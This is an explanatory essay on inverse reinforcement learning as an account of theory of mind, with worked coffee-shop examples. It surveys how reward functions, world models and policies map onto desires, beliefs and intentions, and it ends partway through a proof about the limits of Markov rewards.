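# Beliefs, desires and intentions in inverse reinforcement learning: open problems

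## What do "theory of mind" and "inverse reinforcement learning" mean?

Theory of mind is the capacity to explain and predict what others do by attributing mental states to them. Psychologists have studied it in apes, children and adults since the late 1970s. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical scale of what someone was trying to achieve, from a record of that person's behaviour. Because both infer something in a person's mind from what the person does, several researchers have proposed IRL as the algorithm behind theory of mind. It would describe the computation people carry out when they make sense of each other's actions, and provide a way to build machines that can do the same. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, review the existing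 methods in light of that proposal and credit the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger with a recent outline of it.

### Explaining an action by a belief and a desire

Maya leaves her office at three o'clock and turns left. A colleague who sees her from the window can easily explain that she wants coffee and believes the café at the left end of the street is open. Because of this desire and belief, she forms an intention to go to the café, and so she starts walking. Explaining actions by beliefs, desires and intentions in this way is called folk psychology. The explanation needs both the belief and the desire, because Maya would have no reason to go to a café unless she wanted something there, and she wouldn't know which way to walk without some idea of where to find coffee.

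Now suppose the café closed down this morning, and the colleague has heard but Maya hasn't. The colleague still expects her to turn left, because the prediction depends on what Maya believes, not on whether the café is open.

David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term "theory of mind" in a 1978 paper that asked whether chimpanzees have one. Philosophers who commented on the paper pointed out that an animal can predict others quite well by looking at the world and ignoring their minds, as long as everyone's beliefs are true. The false-belief test rules out this strategy. In the version that Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and his mother moves it while he is away. The experimenter then asks a child where the boy will look. A child who tracks the boy's belief names the cupboard, while one who tracks only the chocolate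 names the new place. According to Liu and Spelke's (2017) summary of the developmental evidence, children attribute beliefs and desires to others by the age of five, and do so by assuming that people plan their actions to maximise utility.

That assumption makes it plausible to describe the scheme mathematically. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called it the principle of rationality: people tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given their beliefs. Infants seem to apply a simpler version that leaves out beliefs. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and their colleagues found that babies of six to twelve months, watching shapes move about a screen, could use any two of the surroundings, the action and the goal to form an expectation about the third. To do this, they need only assume that the shape takes an efficient route through its actual surroundings.

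Ruiz-Serra and Harré cite work from 1978, the year the term "theory of mind" was introduced, that inferred goals and plans from verbal descriptions of actions. They also cite a later extension in which the actor (the agent whose behaviour is seen) and the observer (the person or program doing the inferring) could hold different beliefs. Much of this early work relied on logic and on stored scripts of typical activities. Later probabilistic methods needed to know in advance how likely each action was under each goal, or had to estimate it from many examples. The principle of rationality can avoid both requirements, because an observer with a model of how actors plan can calculate what someone with a given goal would do, even in a place where nobody has yet watched them.

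### Sequential choice as a Markov decision process

The usual model of planning is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts, and Maya's street will do for all of them:

- a set of states $S$, here her possible positions on the street;
- a set of actions $A$, here one step left or one step right;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (here every step succeeds);
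- a reward function $R(s, a)$, here −1 for each step until she reaches the café she wants, and 0 from then on;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, usually just below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the actor can expect from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

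The Q-function gives the value of taking one particular action now and choosing as well as possible afterwards, and the best achievable value of a state is the largest of its Q-values:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_{a} Q(s,a)$$

We can set $\gamma = 1$ because the problem ends when Maya arrives. If she stands $d$ steps from her café, a step towards it has the value $-d$, because that step and the $d-1 that remain each have a reward of $-1$. A step away has the value $-(d+2)$, because she takes the wrong step, undoes it, and then walks the original $d$ steps. The two values differ by 2 wherever she stands between the two ends.

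A perfect planner would take the better step every time. People do not, and a model that gives zero probability to every mistake breaks down at the first one it meets. Most work on IRL therefore uses the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are more probable but worse ones remain possible:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a')\big)}$$

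The parameter $\beta$ sets how strongly the actor favours better actions. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the actor comes closer to always choosing the best one. Ruiz-Serra and Harré interpret $\beta$ as the level of rationality that the observer attributes to the actor.

In an MDP the actor sees the state, so the model cannot represent Maya not knowing that the café has closed. This is an important limitation for theory of mind. The usual remedy is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the actor acts on a probability distribution over states.

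### The problem turned round

Reinforcement learning takes a reward function and finds a good policy. Stuart Russell named the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning, in 1998. As Ruiz-Serra and Harré report his definition, the task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if available. This definition allows for what the agent could perceive, which bears on what it could believe, but the observer has to infer only the reward function.

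The first algorithms came two years later. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began with the easiest case, where the observer knows the actor's whole policy and the transition probabilities. A reward function $R$ then explains a deterministic policy $\pi$ exactly when, in every state, the action the actor takes is at least as good as every alternative:

$$Q^{\pi}_{R}\big(s, \pi(s)\big) \;\geq\; Q^{\pi}_{R}(s, a) \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } a$$

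Here $Q^{\pi}_{R}$ is the value, under reward $R$, of taking one action and following $\pi$ from then on. With the policy fixed, this value is linear in the rewards, so the conditions are linear inequalities and linear programming can search for rewards that meet them. Far too many rewards do, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. To choose among the rewards that meet the conditions, Ng and Russell maximized the total margin by which the observed actions beat the next-best actions, minus a penalty for large rewards. They then extended the method to large state spaces, by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, and to the realistic case in which the observer has only some recorded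 trajectories.

The margin is awkward to apply to human data because it assumes that the demonstrator clearly outperforms every alternative. As Rawat and Rust (2026) object in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and the features miss things the demonstrator cared about. Probabilistic methods followed the margin-based ones.

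*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced maximum-entropy IRL, which looks for a policy whose expected feature totals match those in the recorded behaviour. If the features of a driver's route are minutes, turns and miles of motorway, the observer adds them up over the recorded trips and looks for a policy with the same expected totals. Many policies qualify, so the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, because it assumes the least beyond what the data show. The solution is a softmax policy, and the multipliers on the matching constraints are the reward weights. To find these weights, a program computes the policy for its current weights, compares that policy's expected totals with the recorded ones, shifts each weight in the direction of the difference, and repeats until the totals match. The 2008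 version measured the entropy of whole trajectories, which works when actions have deterministic outcomes but otherwise makes the actor look too fond of risk. A 2010 revision, maximum causal entropy IRL, counts only the randomness in the actor's choices. It was the most popular formulation of IRL by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

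Bayesian IRL, due to Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, does not settle on one reward function at all. The observer begins with a prior probability for each candidate reward and updates it on the observed behaviour $D$, a series of states and actions, with the softmax rule as the likelihood:

$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{t} \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s_t, a_t)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q_R(s_t, a')\big)}$$

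The result is a distribution over rewards, which the program explores by random sampling. The distribution is suitably wide when the observer has seen little behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that the margin method of 2000 amounts to picking the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards of zero in most places. Rawat and Rust point out that the Q-values in the Bayesian version oddly assume faultless choices from the next step onwards, although the same formula has the actor making errors at every step. Maximum-entropy IRL includes the later randomness in its values.

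### The same formula in economics

Economists used the softmax policy for sequential decisions before computer scientists named IRL. In 1987 John Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine and paid for routine maintenance or replaced it at a large one-time cost. The course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* teach the case as an instance of IRL, because Rust wanted to find the payoffs that would explain Zurcher's decisions. He assumed that Zurcher always chose the best action, but that some of what Zurcher considered was hidden from the economist. The model represents these hidden factors as a random addition to the payoff of each action. If the additions follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel, or extreme value, distribution, the softmax formula gives exactly the probability that an outsider should assign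 to each action, with $1/\beta$ as the spread of the additions.

Rawat and Rust call the economists' model under these assumptions nearly isomorphic to maximum causal entropy IRL, and say the two fields began independently. Their claim of independence needs a small qualification because, according to Ruiz-Serra and Harré, Russell's 1998 paper already pointed to the econometric practice of giving the reward a fixed form with a few unknown parameters. Even so, the two groups seem to have arrived at equivalent choice rules independently.

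Bayesian IRL, Rust's model and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning share the formula but interpret it differently, and the interpretation matters for theory of mind. Suppose Maya steps to the right on her way to the café on the left. In Bayesian IRL, that step is an error. In Rust's model, it is the best choice for a reason the observer cannot see, such as a friend across the road. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the actor places some value on variety itself. All three can give the step the same probability, but they imply different states of mind.

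### Inverse planning

Cognitive scientists came to the problem with a different question: do people themselves infer goals in this way? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, described action understanding as the inversion of a model of approximately rational action. The fuller statement is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. They compare it with vision. Computer graphics goes from a scene to an image and vision goes back from the image to the scene; planning goes from a goal to actions, and the observer goes back from the actions to the goal. The step back is Bayes' rule:

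$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \; P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The likelihood comes from planning in an MDP with the softmax rule, and the prior is the probability the observer assigns to each candidate goal before seeing the actor act. Each goal is a simple reward function that gives a small negative reward for every action until the actor reaches the desired state. Inverse planning over goals is therefore Bayesian IRL with a short list of candidate reward functions.

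Maya's street shows the arithmetic. There is a café at each end, and the colleague thinks them equally likely as her destination. The value gap between a step towards her café and a step away from it is 2. With $\beta = 1$, the probability that she steps towards the café she wants is

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

and the probability that she steps the other way is 0.12. She steps left. Since the prior is even, the probability that she wants the left café is $0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88$. After a second step to the left it is

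$$\frac{0.88^{2}}{0.88^{2} + 0.12^{2}} \approx 0.98$$

Each step left multiplies the odds by $e^2$, about 7.4, and each step right divides them by the same factor, so one step each way returns the colleague to her original belief. These probabilities depend on her assumptions. If she thinks Maya is half as consistent ($\beta = 0.5$), one step left raises the probability only to 0.73, and two steps raise it to 0.88. If she starts out only 10% confident in the left café, because Maya usually goes to the other one, the first step raises that to 0.45 and the second to 0.86. The colleague can also predict Maya's next step. After one step left from an even prior, the chance that the next step is also to the left is $0.88 \times 0.88 + 0.12 \times 0.12$, or about 0.79.

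Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements change like this. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot cross a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals and a wall, which in some conditions had a gap to pass through. A cover story described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. In each of 99 stimuli, the animation paused partway and participants rated how likely each goal was. The researchers compared the average ratings with the predictions of several models. One gave the dot a single fixed goal, another allowed the goal to change along the way, and another allowed a subgoal, such as a stop on the way to somewhere else. They also compared these models with a simple rule of thumb, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards.

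The model with changeable goals fitted best. Its predictions followed the ratings closely, including when the dot had passed the wall and a single step settled a question that had been open until then. The fixed-goal model and the rule of thumb could not have fitted better, because they are special cases of the changeable-goal model, with the chance of a switch after each step set to 0 and 1 respectively. The best-fitting value was 0.25, well inside that range, so people apparently combine evidence from the whole path but give less weight to its older parts.

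The experiment also made the observer's job easier than it is on a real street. Participants knew that the dot had a goal, which three goals were possible, and that walls stopped it. The dot had no beliefs that could be false. The 2009 models formalise the infants' scheme of surroundings, goal and action. The paper sketches a fuller scheme, in which beliefs depend on what the actor has been able to perceive, but does not implement it. Its evidence is about how people infer goals, and a participant could do well in the experiment without being able to pass a false-belief test.

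### Two reasons to join the fields

Psychologists want a model of human social reasoning. "She wants coffee and thinks the café is open" is a good explanation, but it isn't quantitative. An IRL-style model predicts how confident an observer should be in such an explanation after seeing two steps and after three, and an experimenter can compare those predictions with what people report. Ng and Russell already gave the study of human and animal learning as one of the two uses of IRL.

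Their other use was to build machines that act well, which requires defining "well". The rules of chess define what counts as winning, but nobody has a formula for a clean table or a properly scrambled egg. IRL lets a designer learn the reward from the behaviour of people who already know what they want. A reward function is usually a more compact description of that behaviour than a record of the actions to copy, and it can guide choices in situations that the demonstrations never covered. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust is in Google Maps, where a program used 110 million trips to estimate a preference function over routes. The function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of route recommendations by 16 to 24%.

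Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, argue that engineers need both forward and inverse models of people. A forward model predicts what a person with given beliefs and goals will do. An inverse model infers a person's beliefs and goals from their actions, which a machine has to do before it can help them. Engineers also need to know how people make these inferences, because people will make them about machines too. For example, they will read intentions into a robot arm that swings towards them.

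The two projects can use all the same equations above but have different criteria for success. A model of human social reasoning should reproduce people's judgements of each other, including their mistakes, such as regularly taking an accident to be intentional. A machine that serves people has to infer their actual preferences correctly, even when a human observer would get them wrong. Both projects also depend on which part of the algorithm represents which mental state, and researchers have not agreed on this. Reward is the obvious candidate for desire, but no part of the MDP obviously corresponds to belief or intention.

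## Which part of the algorithm stands for which mental state?

*Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (Jara-Ettinger, 2019) draws folk psychology and reinforcement learning as two diagrams of the same shape. In the psychological diagram, beliefs and desires together determine a person's intentions, which guide their actions, and the outcomes change their beliefs. In the reinforcement learning diagram, a world model and a reward function together produce a policy, acting on it changes the state, and the actor revises the world model in response. In this comparison, beliefs correspond to the world model, desires to the reward function and intentions to the policy.

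Theory of mind then means working backwards through the second diagram to infer both the actor's reward function and the actor's model of the world. Ng and Russell's observer already knew the transition probabilities and had to infer only the reward function.

Jara-Ettinger admits that there is little agreement in practice about which part of the algorithm stands for which mental state. Researchers have taken the reward function to be a goal, a desire, or an intention formed for a particular context, and each reading has a working model. In their 2009 experiments with the dot in the maze, Baker and colleagues used the reward function to represent a goal, a state to reach. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, used it to represent desires. They gave the actor a utility for each thing he might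 obtain and weighed it against the cost of walking there. Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, put desires one level above intentions. In their model, a person can satisfy a desire in several ways, and an intention is one of those ways. The MDP then computes how to carry out the intention and what it would cost.

| Work | What the reward function represents | Where beliefs go | Where intentions go |
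|---|---|---|---|
| Jara-Ettinger | desires | the world model | the policy |
| Baker and colleagues, 2009 | a goal: the state to reach | nowhere separate, because the actor knows the surroundings | nowhere separate from the goal |
| Baker and colleagues, 2017 | desires: a utility for each outcome | a probability distribution over possible worlds | nowhere separate |
| Velez-Ginorio and colleagues | the steps of an intention formed for the occasion | nowhere separate, because the actor knows the surroundings | an ordered list of subgoals that would satisfy the desire |
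| Ruiz-Serra and Harré | desires | the transition model, and how much of the state the actor can observe | methods for imperfect behaviour and for actors with several intentions |

It is odd to call a policy an intention. A policy gives a probability for every action in every state, even on parts of the street Maya will never visit, and doesn't commit her to anything. Once the observer has decided how reliably Maya picks the better action, the world model and reward function also determine the policy, so there is no separate intention to infer.

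### When the café closes

The three readings of the reward function can fit the same walk and still lead to different predictions about what happens next. Suppose the left café is three steps from Maya's office, the right café is five, and each step has a reward of −1. On Monday her colleague watches her walk to the left café and buy a coffee.

Suppose the reward function represents Maya's goal of being at the left café, and she stops incurring costs once she gets there. Now the café closes for good, and Maya knows. The location still exists and the reward function hasn't changed, so the model predicts that she will walk to the locked door and stop there, her goal achieved. Her colleague can assign her a new goal in the model, but can't use Monday's walk to choose it. Baker and colleagues described a fuller scheme in 2009 but didn't implement it. In that scheme, general preferences last from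 one situation to the next and generate a new goal in each.

If the reward function represents desires, it ranks the alternatives too. Say that coffee from the left café is worth 10 to Maya and coffee from the right one 7. Ignoring the walk back, the left café is worth $10 - 3 = 7$ and the right one $7 - 5 = 2$. When the left café closes and she knows it, she should go right, because 2 is better than nothing. If she only finds out at the locked door, the right café is eight steps away and worth $7 - 8 = -1$, so she should give up. These are much better predictions, but her colleague could not have made them from Monday's walk alone. If Maya chose without error, the walk shows only that

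$$U_{\text{left}} - 3 > U_{\text{right}} - 5$$

which is true even if she slightly prefers the coffee on the right and dislikes walking. The rest has to come from other observations or from a prior. It is also unclear how long the numbers last. Baker and colleagues hold desires constant within one episode, while beliefs may change. If the colleague simply carries the numbers over, she should expect Maya to want another coffee ten minutes after the first, unless the state records that Maya has had one.

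The reward function can also represent Monday's intention. Maya wanted coffee, and the left café was one way to get it. When the café closes, that intention lapses but the desire remains, and the colleague can work out other ways to satisfy it, such as the right café or the machine in the office kitchen. Once Maya has had her coffee, none of these options attracts her any more. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues make the same point about breakfast. Before Bob has eaten, the café and a scone at home are both rewarding, and afterwards neither is. On Tuesday the colleague starts again from the desire, and if Maya had coffee at home she may not go out at all. This approach requires the observer to infer an additional layer from the same few steps.

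People's judgements count against the simplest version of the goal reading. In a scenario from the 2017 study, a student leaves his office to find lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner. A ranking of the three trucks and a false belief can explain the detour, but a goal chosen from the places and objects present can't, because the Mexican truck isn't in the scene.

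The evidence for a separate layer of intentions is weaker. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 people an actor's route and asked them to rate what the actor wanted. Their model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.92, against 0.80 for a version based only on whether the route satisfied the desire and how simple the desire was. But that version didn't model how people choose between options, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of intentions.

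People probably have lasting preferences, momentary desires and errands for the day. Problems arise when someone learns a reward function at one of these levels and uses it at another. For example, if a machine infers that Maya's errand on Monday is to get coffee and adopts that errand as its own reward function, it will keep bringing her coffee long after she has had enough.

### Where to put a belief

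Ruiz-Serra and Harré connect beliefs with two parts of the formalism, the transition model and the observability of the state. Maya falsely believes that the café is open, and an observer could represent this belief in either part. In the transition model, the belief is that pushing the door leads to a counter with coffee on it. In a POMDP, "open" and "closed" are part of a hidden state, and Maya gives "open" a high probability. Maya walks left in both versions. At the locked door, the Maya of the POMDP sees the sign, updates her probabilities and leaves. The Maya with a fixed transition model still believes that the next push will work, so she keeps pushing. For her to leave, the observer has to add a rule by which she learns how the world works. This rule corresponds to the arrow from outcomes back to the world model in Jara-Ettinger's diagram.

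Ruiz-Serra and Harré also suggest that the accuracy of an actor's Q-values partly encodes the accuracy of their beliefs. It does so only partly because someone with perfectly accurate beliefs can still have the wrong Q-values if she plans badly.

A POMDP belief also differs from what people ordinarily mean by a belief. It is a probability distribution over every possible state of the world, so an observer who attributes one has to attribute the whole distribution. People ordinarily attribute much less. In an example from Jara-Ettinger, Sally takes a sip from a coffee cup and spits it out, and we infer that she didn't know there was leftover wine in it, but we form no opinion about whether she knows the speed of sound. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) offers a way to connect the distribution to ordinary statements about belief. A language model translates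 a statement about what someone believes into logic, and a program then evaluates how likely the statement is under a probabilistic model of the actor's beliefs, goals and actions. On this approach, "she thinks the café is open" is a claim about the distribution, and many such claims are true of the same distribution.

### What a good mapping has to do

A mapping from parts of the algorithm to mental states should let the observer predict what the actor will do in new situations, explain the actor's behaviour, and answer counterfactual questions about it. If the mapping is meant to model human theory of mind, it should also produce the same attributions that people make. A mapping can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

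*A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* (Cuzzolin, 2026) contrasts theory of mind with programs that predict trajectories by recognising patterns. Such a program may correctly predict where a pedestrian is going without being able to give a reason. Cuzzolin expects mental states to help in rare situations too, where there are few patterns to recognise. But he notes that if the observer learned the theory from observation, it isn't obvious how the theory makes up for missing observations. Inverse planning can cope with unfamiliar places, but only if the goal carries over, which it didn't when the café closed.

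Counterfactuals require more than accurate prediction. Suppose an observer wants to know whether Maya would have turned left if she had known the café was closed. In an MDP the actor knows the state, so the observer can change what Maya knows only by changing the world. In a neighbourhood where everyone always knows which cafés are open, this model might predict everybody's walks very well, but the observer still could not use it to pose the question.

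A model that agrees with human attributions can be inaccurate, because people sometimes misjudge each other. This affects even how researchers set parameters. In the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues fitted $\beta$, the actor's consistency in choosing better actions, to the participants' judgements, so it measures how consistent people expect an actor to be. An engineer who wants to help Maya would have to fit it to Maya's own behaviour. Jara-Ettinger suggests that human theory of mind may succeed because it only approximates how people choose, much as a scientific theory benefits from simplification. If he is right, a faithful model of human theory of mind may have to leave out details of decision-making that are included in reinforcement learning.

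### Must the attributed states exist?

So far the observer has assumed that there is a fact about what Maya desires. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance complicates that assumption. An observer who takes this stance treats a system as a rational agent, whatever it is made of, and predicts its behaviour from the beliefs and desires it should have given its purpose. The physical stance instead predicts behaviour from the system's internal workings. The observer chooses whether to take the intentional stance, and on Dennett's view it is much more productive for some systems than for others. A reward function would then be a good account of Maya's desires if it predicted her behaviour well, and nobody would need to find one in her head.

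McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn a version of this idea into mathematics. They begin with a system that receives sensor values and produces actions, and they assume that the observer knows its whole policy $\pi$, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer attributes to it a "teleo-environment" $\varepsilon$, an imagined world that receives the system's actions and returns sensor values, along with a success signal that the system can't see. The attribution is permissible if the system behaves optimally for that world:

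$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} \Pr\big(\text{success occurs at least once} \mid \pi', \varepsilon\big)$$

The imagined world represents both what the system believes and what it is trying to do. It does not have to resemble the world the system is actually in. IRL usually keeps the environment and the goal separate and assumes the observer knows the environment, whereas here the observer varies both together.

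Every system meets this condition, because every system has at least one permissible attribution, though it may be trivial. If success is impossible whatever the system does, then everything it does is optimal, just as every policy is optimal for a reward of zero. For any deterministic policy, we can also construct a teleo-environment in which that policy is the only optimal one, by making success impossible as soon as the system deviates from it. Maya would then be walking left because she believed that a single step to the right would make success impossible. This attribution predicts every step she takes but is useless as an explanation. McGregor and colleagues describe the result as a kind of no-go theorem, because it means that an observer can't identify agents just by checking whether some goal and belief fit their behaviour.

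McGregor and colleagues also have a result about how attributed beliefs change. Suppose that a system's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to place X, where action A would succeed again. If the move fails, it takes the system to place Y, where only action B succeeds. The system can't tell X from Y. It needs to succeed only once, so it should always choose B, because its choice matters only if the first move failed. An observer may say that the system is certain it's at Y. This follows from an update rule they call value-laden filtering, in which the system updates on what it has sensed and also on not having succeeded yet, even if it has. The observer may instead say that the system thinks it is probably at X, as ordinary Bayesian updating implies, but must then rewrite the goal so that success can happen only once. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but the system's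 belief that it's at Y is 1 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge which permissible attribution is better, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in the limits on a system's memory and other resources.

Realists about mental states think something more basic is missing. Fred Dretske and Hans Jonas, for example, accept that a thermostat behaves in some ways as if it were an agent but deny that it is one. McGregor and colleagues take no position on this, since their theory is about as-if agency and leaves open what else a true agent might need. The folk concept of belief gives the realist some support. As Baker and colleagues describe it, a belief is an effect of what someone has perceived and previously believed,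 and a cause of what they do. Someone who says that Maya turned left because she thought the café was open seems to be saying what caused her to turn, as well as offering a convenient way to predict it.

The internal form of a belief may also affect behaviour. Someone can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both beliefs describe the same state of the world, so the teleo-environment can't distinguish them. But a person may need time to infer the second from the first, or may get the multiplication wrong, and McGregor and colleagues think that explaining patterns of delays and errors would require considerable additional machinery.

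A psychologist who studies observers can mostly set this dispute aside. When people attribute goals to a dot on a screen, the psychologist can model the attribution without supposing that the dot has goals. The dispute is harder to set aside when a machine is meant to give Maya what she wants. If several attributions fit her behaviour and no fact about her favours one of them, it's hard to see how the machine could be wrong, yet Maya can still be disappointed. A defender of the intentional stance could reply that her complaint is more behaviour, which rules out some of the attributions. That's reasonable, but it makes the machine's success depend on Maya having the chance to complain.

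### Rules for building models

McGregor and colleagues allow any attribution that makes the behaviour optimal. A stricter approach would also require the attribution to make sense as a model of a mind. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) propose that a theory of mind is a small programming language, and that thinking about a particular person is like writing a program in it. A model of a student among food trucks is only one application of the theory, just as a circuit diagram is only one application of the theory of electromagnetism. Their example is memo, an existing language for building such models, whose keywords include "knows", "wants", "thinks" and "chooses".

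Suppose Zoe wants to meet Ali, who has gone to one of two equally attractive bars, and she doesn't know which. She can't do better than a 50% chance. In a general-purpose probabilistic language, it's easy to write a program that gives a high weight to every outcome in which they meet. If meeting is worth 10 to Zoe and the softmax rule sets the weights, the program reports a chance of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 1} \approx 0.99995$$

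The program mistakenly treats Ali's location as something Zoe can choose. Memo records who chooses each quantity and who is uncertain about it, and it rejects any model in which Zoe acts on a fact she doesn't know. For Chandra and colleagues, the theory consists of restrictions like this one.

This complicates the pairing of beliefs with the world model. A model of someone in a maze has to include that walls are solid, but Chandra and colleagues argue that this fact belongs to intuitive physics, and that theory of mind contributes only the rule that people act on what they believe about the walls. They regard POMDPs and similar formalisms as theory-like too, because these are more abstract than any particular model and have built-in assumptions about agents. A language can express what several such formalisms express, and more. The support for the proposal comes from worked examples, and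 experiments are needed to test whether people's reasoning obeys memo's restrictions.

The restrictions also don't determine which mental state the reward function represents. In memo's simplest example, the statement about Ali's choice contains his desire as a formula, the quality of the bar minus the distance to it. The formula could represent a lasting taste, what Ali wants this evening, or an errand he has already decided on, and memo would run the same program in each case.

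## Can a reward function express what a person wants?

Most of the models so far represent a desire as a number attached to a state or an outcome, such as 10 for coffee from the left café. Jara-Ettinger objects that people's desires have a logical and temporal structure that these numbers leave out. Someone may enjoy coffee only after eating, or find it more appealing in the morning. She may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or like coffee and milk separately but not together.

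Better features, or a state that records more information, can handle all of these examples. Other desires cannot be expressed by any reward function of the usual kind. Even a reward function that predicts someone's choices perfectly may not show whether she wants a thing for itself or for what it leads to.

### Coffee with sugar

Suppose the observer uses a weighted sum of features as the reward, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Let $c$ be 1 if Maya has coffee and 0 if she doesn't, and let $s$ do the same for sugar:

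$$R = w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

If neither coffee alone nor sugar alone is worth anything to her, $w_c$ and $w_s$ must both be 0, and then coffee with sugar also gets a reward of 0. We can fix this by adding the product $cs$ as a feature, which equals 1 only when she has both, and setting $R = 10\,cs$. Products also work for someone who likes coffee or milk but not the two together. With $m$ for milk, $R = 10c + 10m - 20cm$ gives 10 for either drink alone and 0 for both.

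The limit comes from the choice of features, but somebody has to think of the right product of features in advance. Twenty ingredients have 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. The algorithm's output also doesn't show when a product is missing. Suppose Maya has coffee with a spoonful of sugar on half of her days and nothing on the others, while her colleague Sam has black coffee on half of his days and a spoonful of sugar on the rest. Both average half a coffee and half a spoonful of sugar a day. With only those two features, maximum-entropy IRL matches the same averages for both people, so it infers the same desires.

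### Coffee only after eating

Maya's office now has a bakery two steps to its right and the café three steps to its left. Coffee is worth 10 to her if she has eaten and nothing if she hasn't, and each step reduces her total reward by 1. When she is hungry, her best plan is to walk two steps right, eat, and walk five steps left, for a total of $10 - 7 = 3$. She leaves her office going right, and a few minutes later she passes it going left.

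If the state contains only Maya's position, no reward function can reproduce her plan. Coffee must have the same reward whether or not she has eaten, so a reward function can at best make left and right equally good at the office. The colleague would then expect Maya to go left or right with equal probability each time she passes the door.

The state needs a memory. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues published a way to supply one in 2018, called a reward machine. It has a small number of memory states, events move it from one to another, and each move has a reward. Two memory states are enough for Maya:

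| Memory | Event | Reward | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| hasn't eaten | drinks coffee | 0 | hasn't eaten |
| hasn't eaten | eats | 0 | has eaten |
| has eaten | eats | 0 | has eaten |
| has eaten | drinks coffee | 10 | hasn't eaten |

The last row resets the memory, so the model no longer predicts that she will want another coffee ten minutes after the first. If we treat her position and the memory together as the state, we have an ordinary MDP again, and the usual algorithms apply. This MDP has twice as many states as the original, and ten independent yes-or-no memories would multiply the original number by 1,024.

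An observer also may not know which state the machine is in. If Maya ate at home, the machine has already changed state, but a colleague who has watched her only since nine o'clock doesn't know that. The colleague has to infer the memory state along with the reward, and must first guess which events the memory should record.

### Coffee in one break, tea in the other

A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. In one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward function expresses the task if it makes all of those policies optimal and every other policy worse.

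They proved that some tasks have no such reward function, and two states and two actions are enough to show it. The acceptable policies in their example choose each action in exactly one of the two states. Maya would have a desire like this if she had two breaks a day and wanted coffee in one and tea in the other, in either order. Write $r_1$ for the rewards in the morning break and $r_2$ for those in the afternoon. Whatever the numbers are,

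$$\underbrace{[r_1(\text{coffee}) + r_2(\text{tea})] + [r_1(\text{tea}) + r_2(\text{coffee})]}_{\text{the two days she wants}} = \underbrace{[r_1(\text{coffee}) + r_2(\text{coffee})] + [r_1(\text{tea}) + r_2(\text{tea})]}_{\text{the two days she doesn't want}}$$

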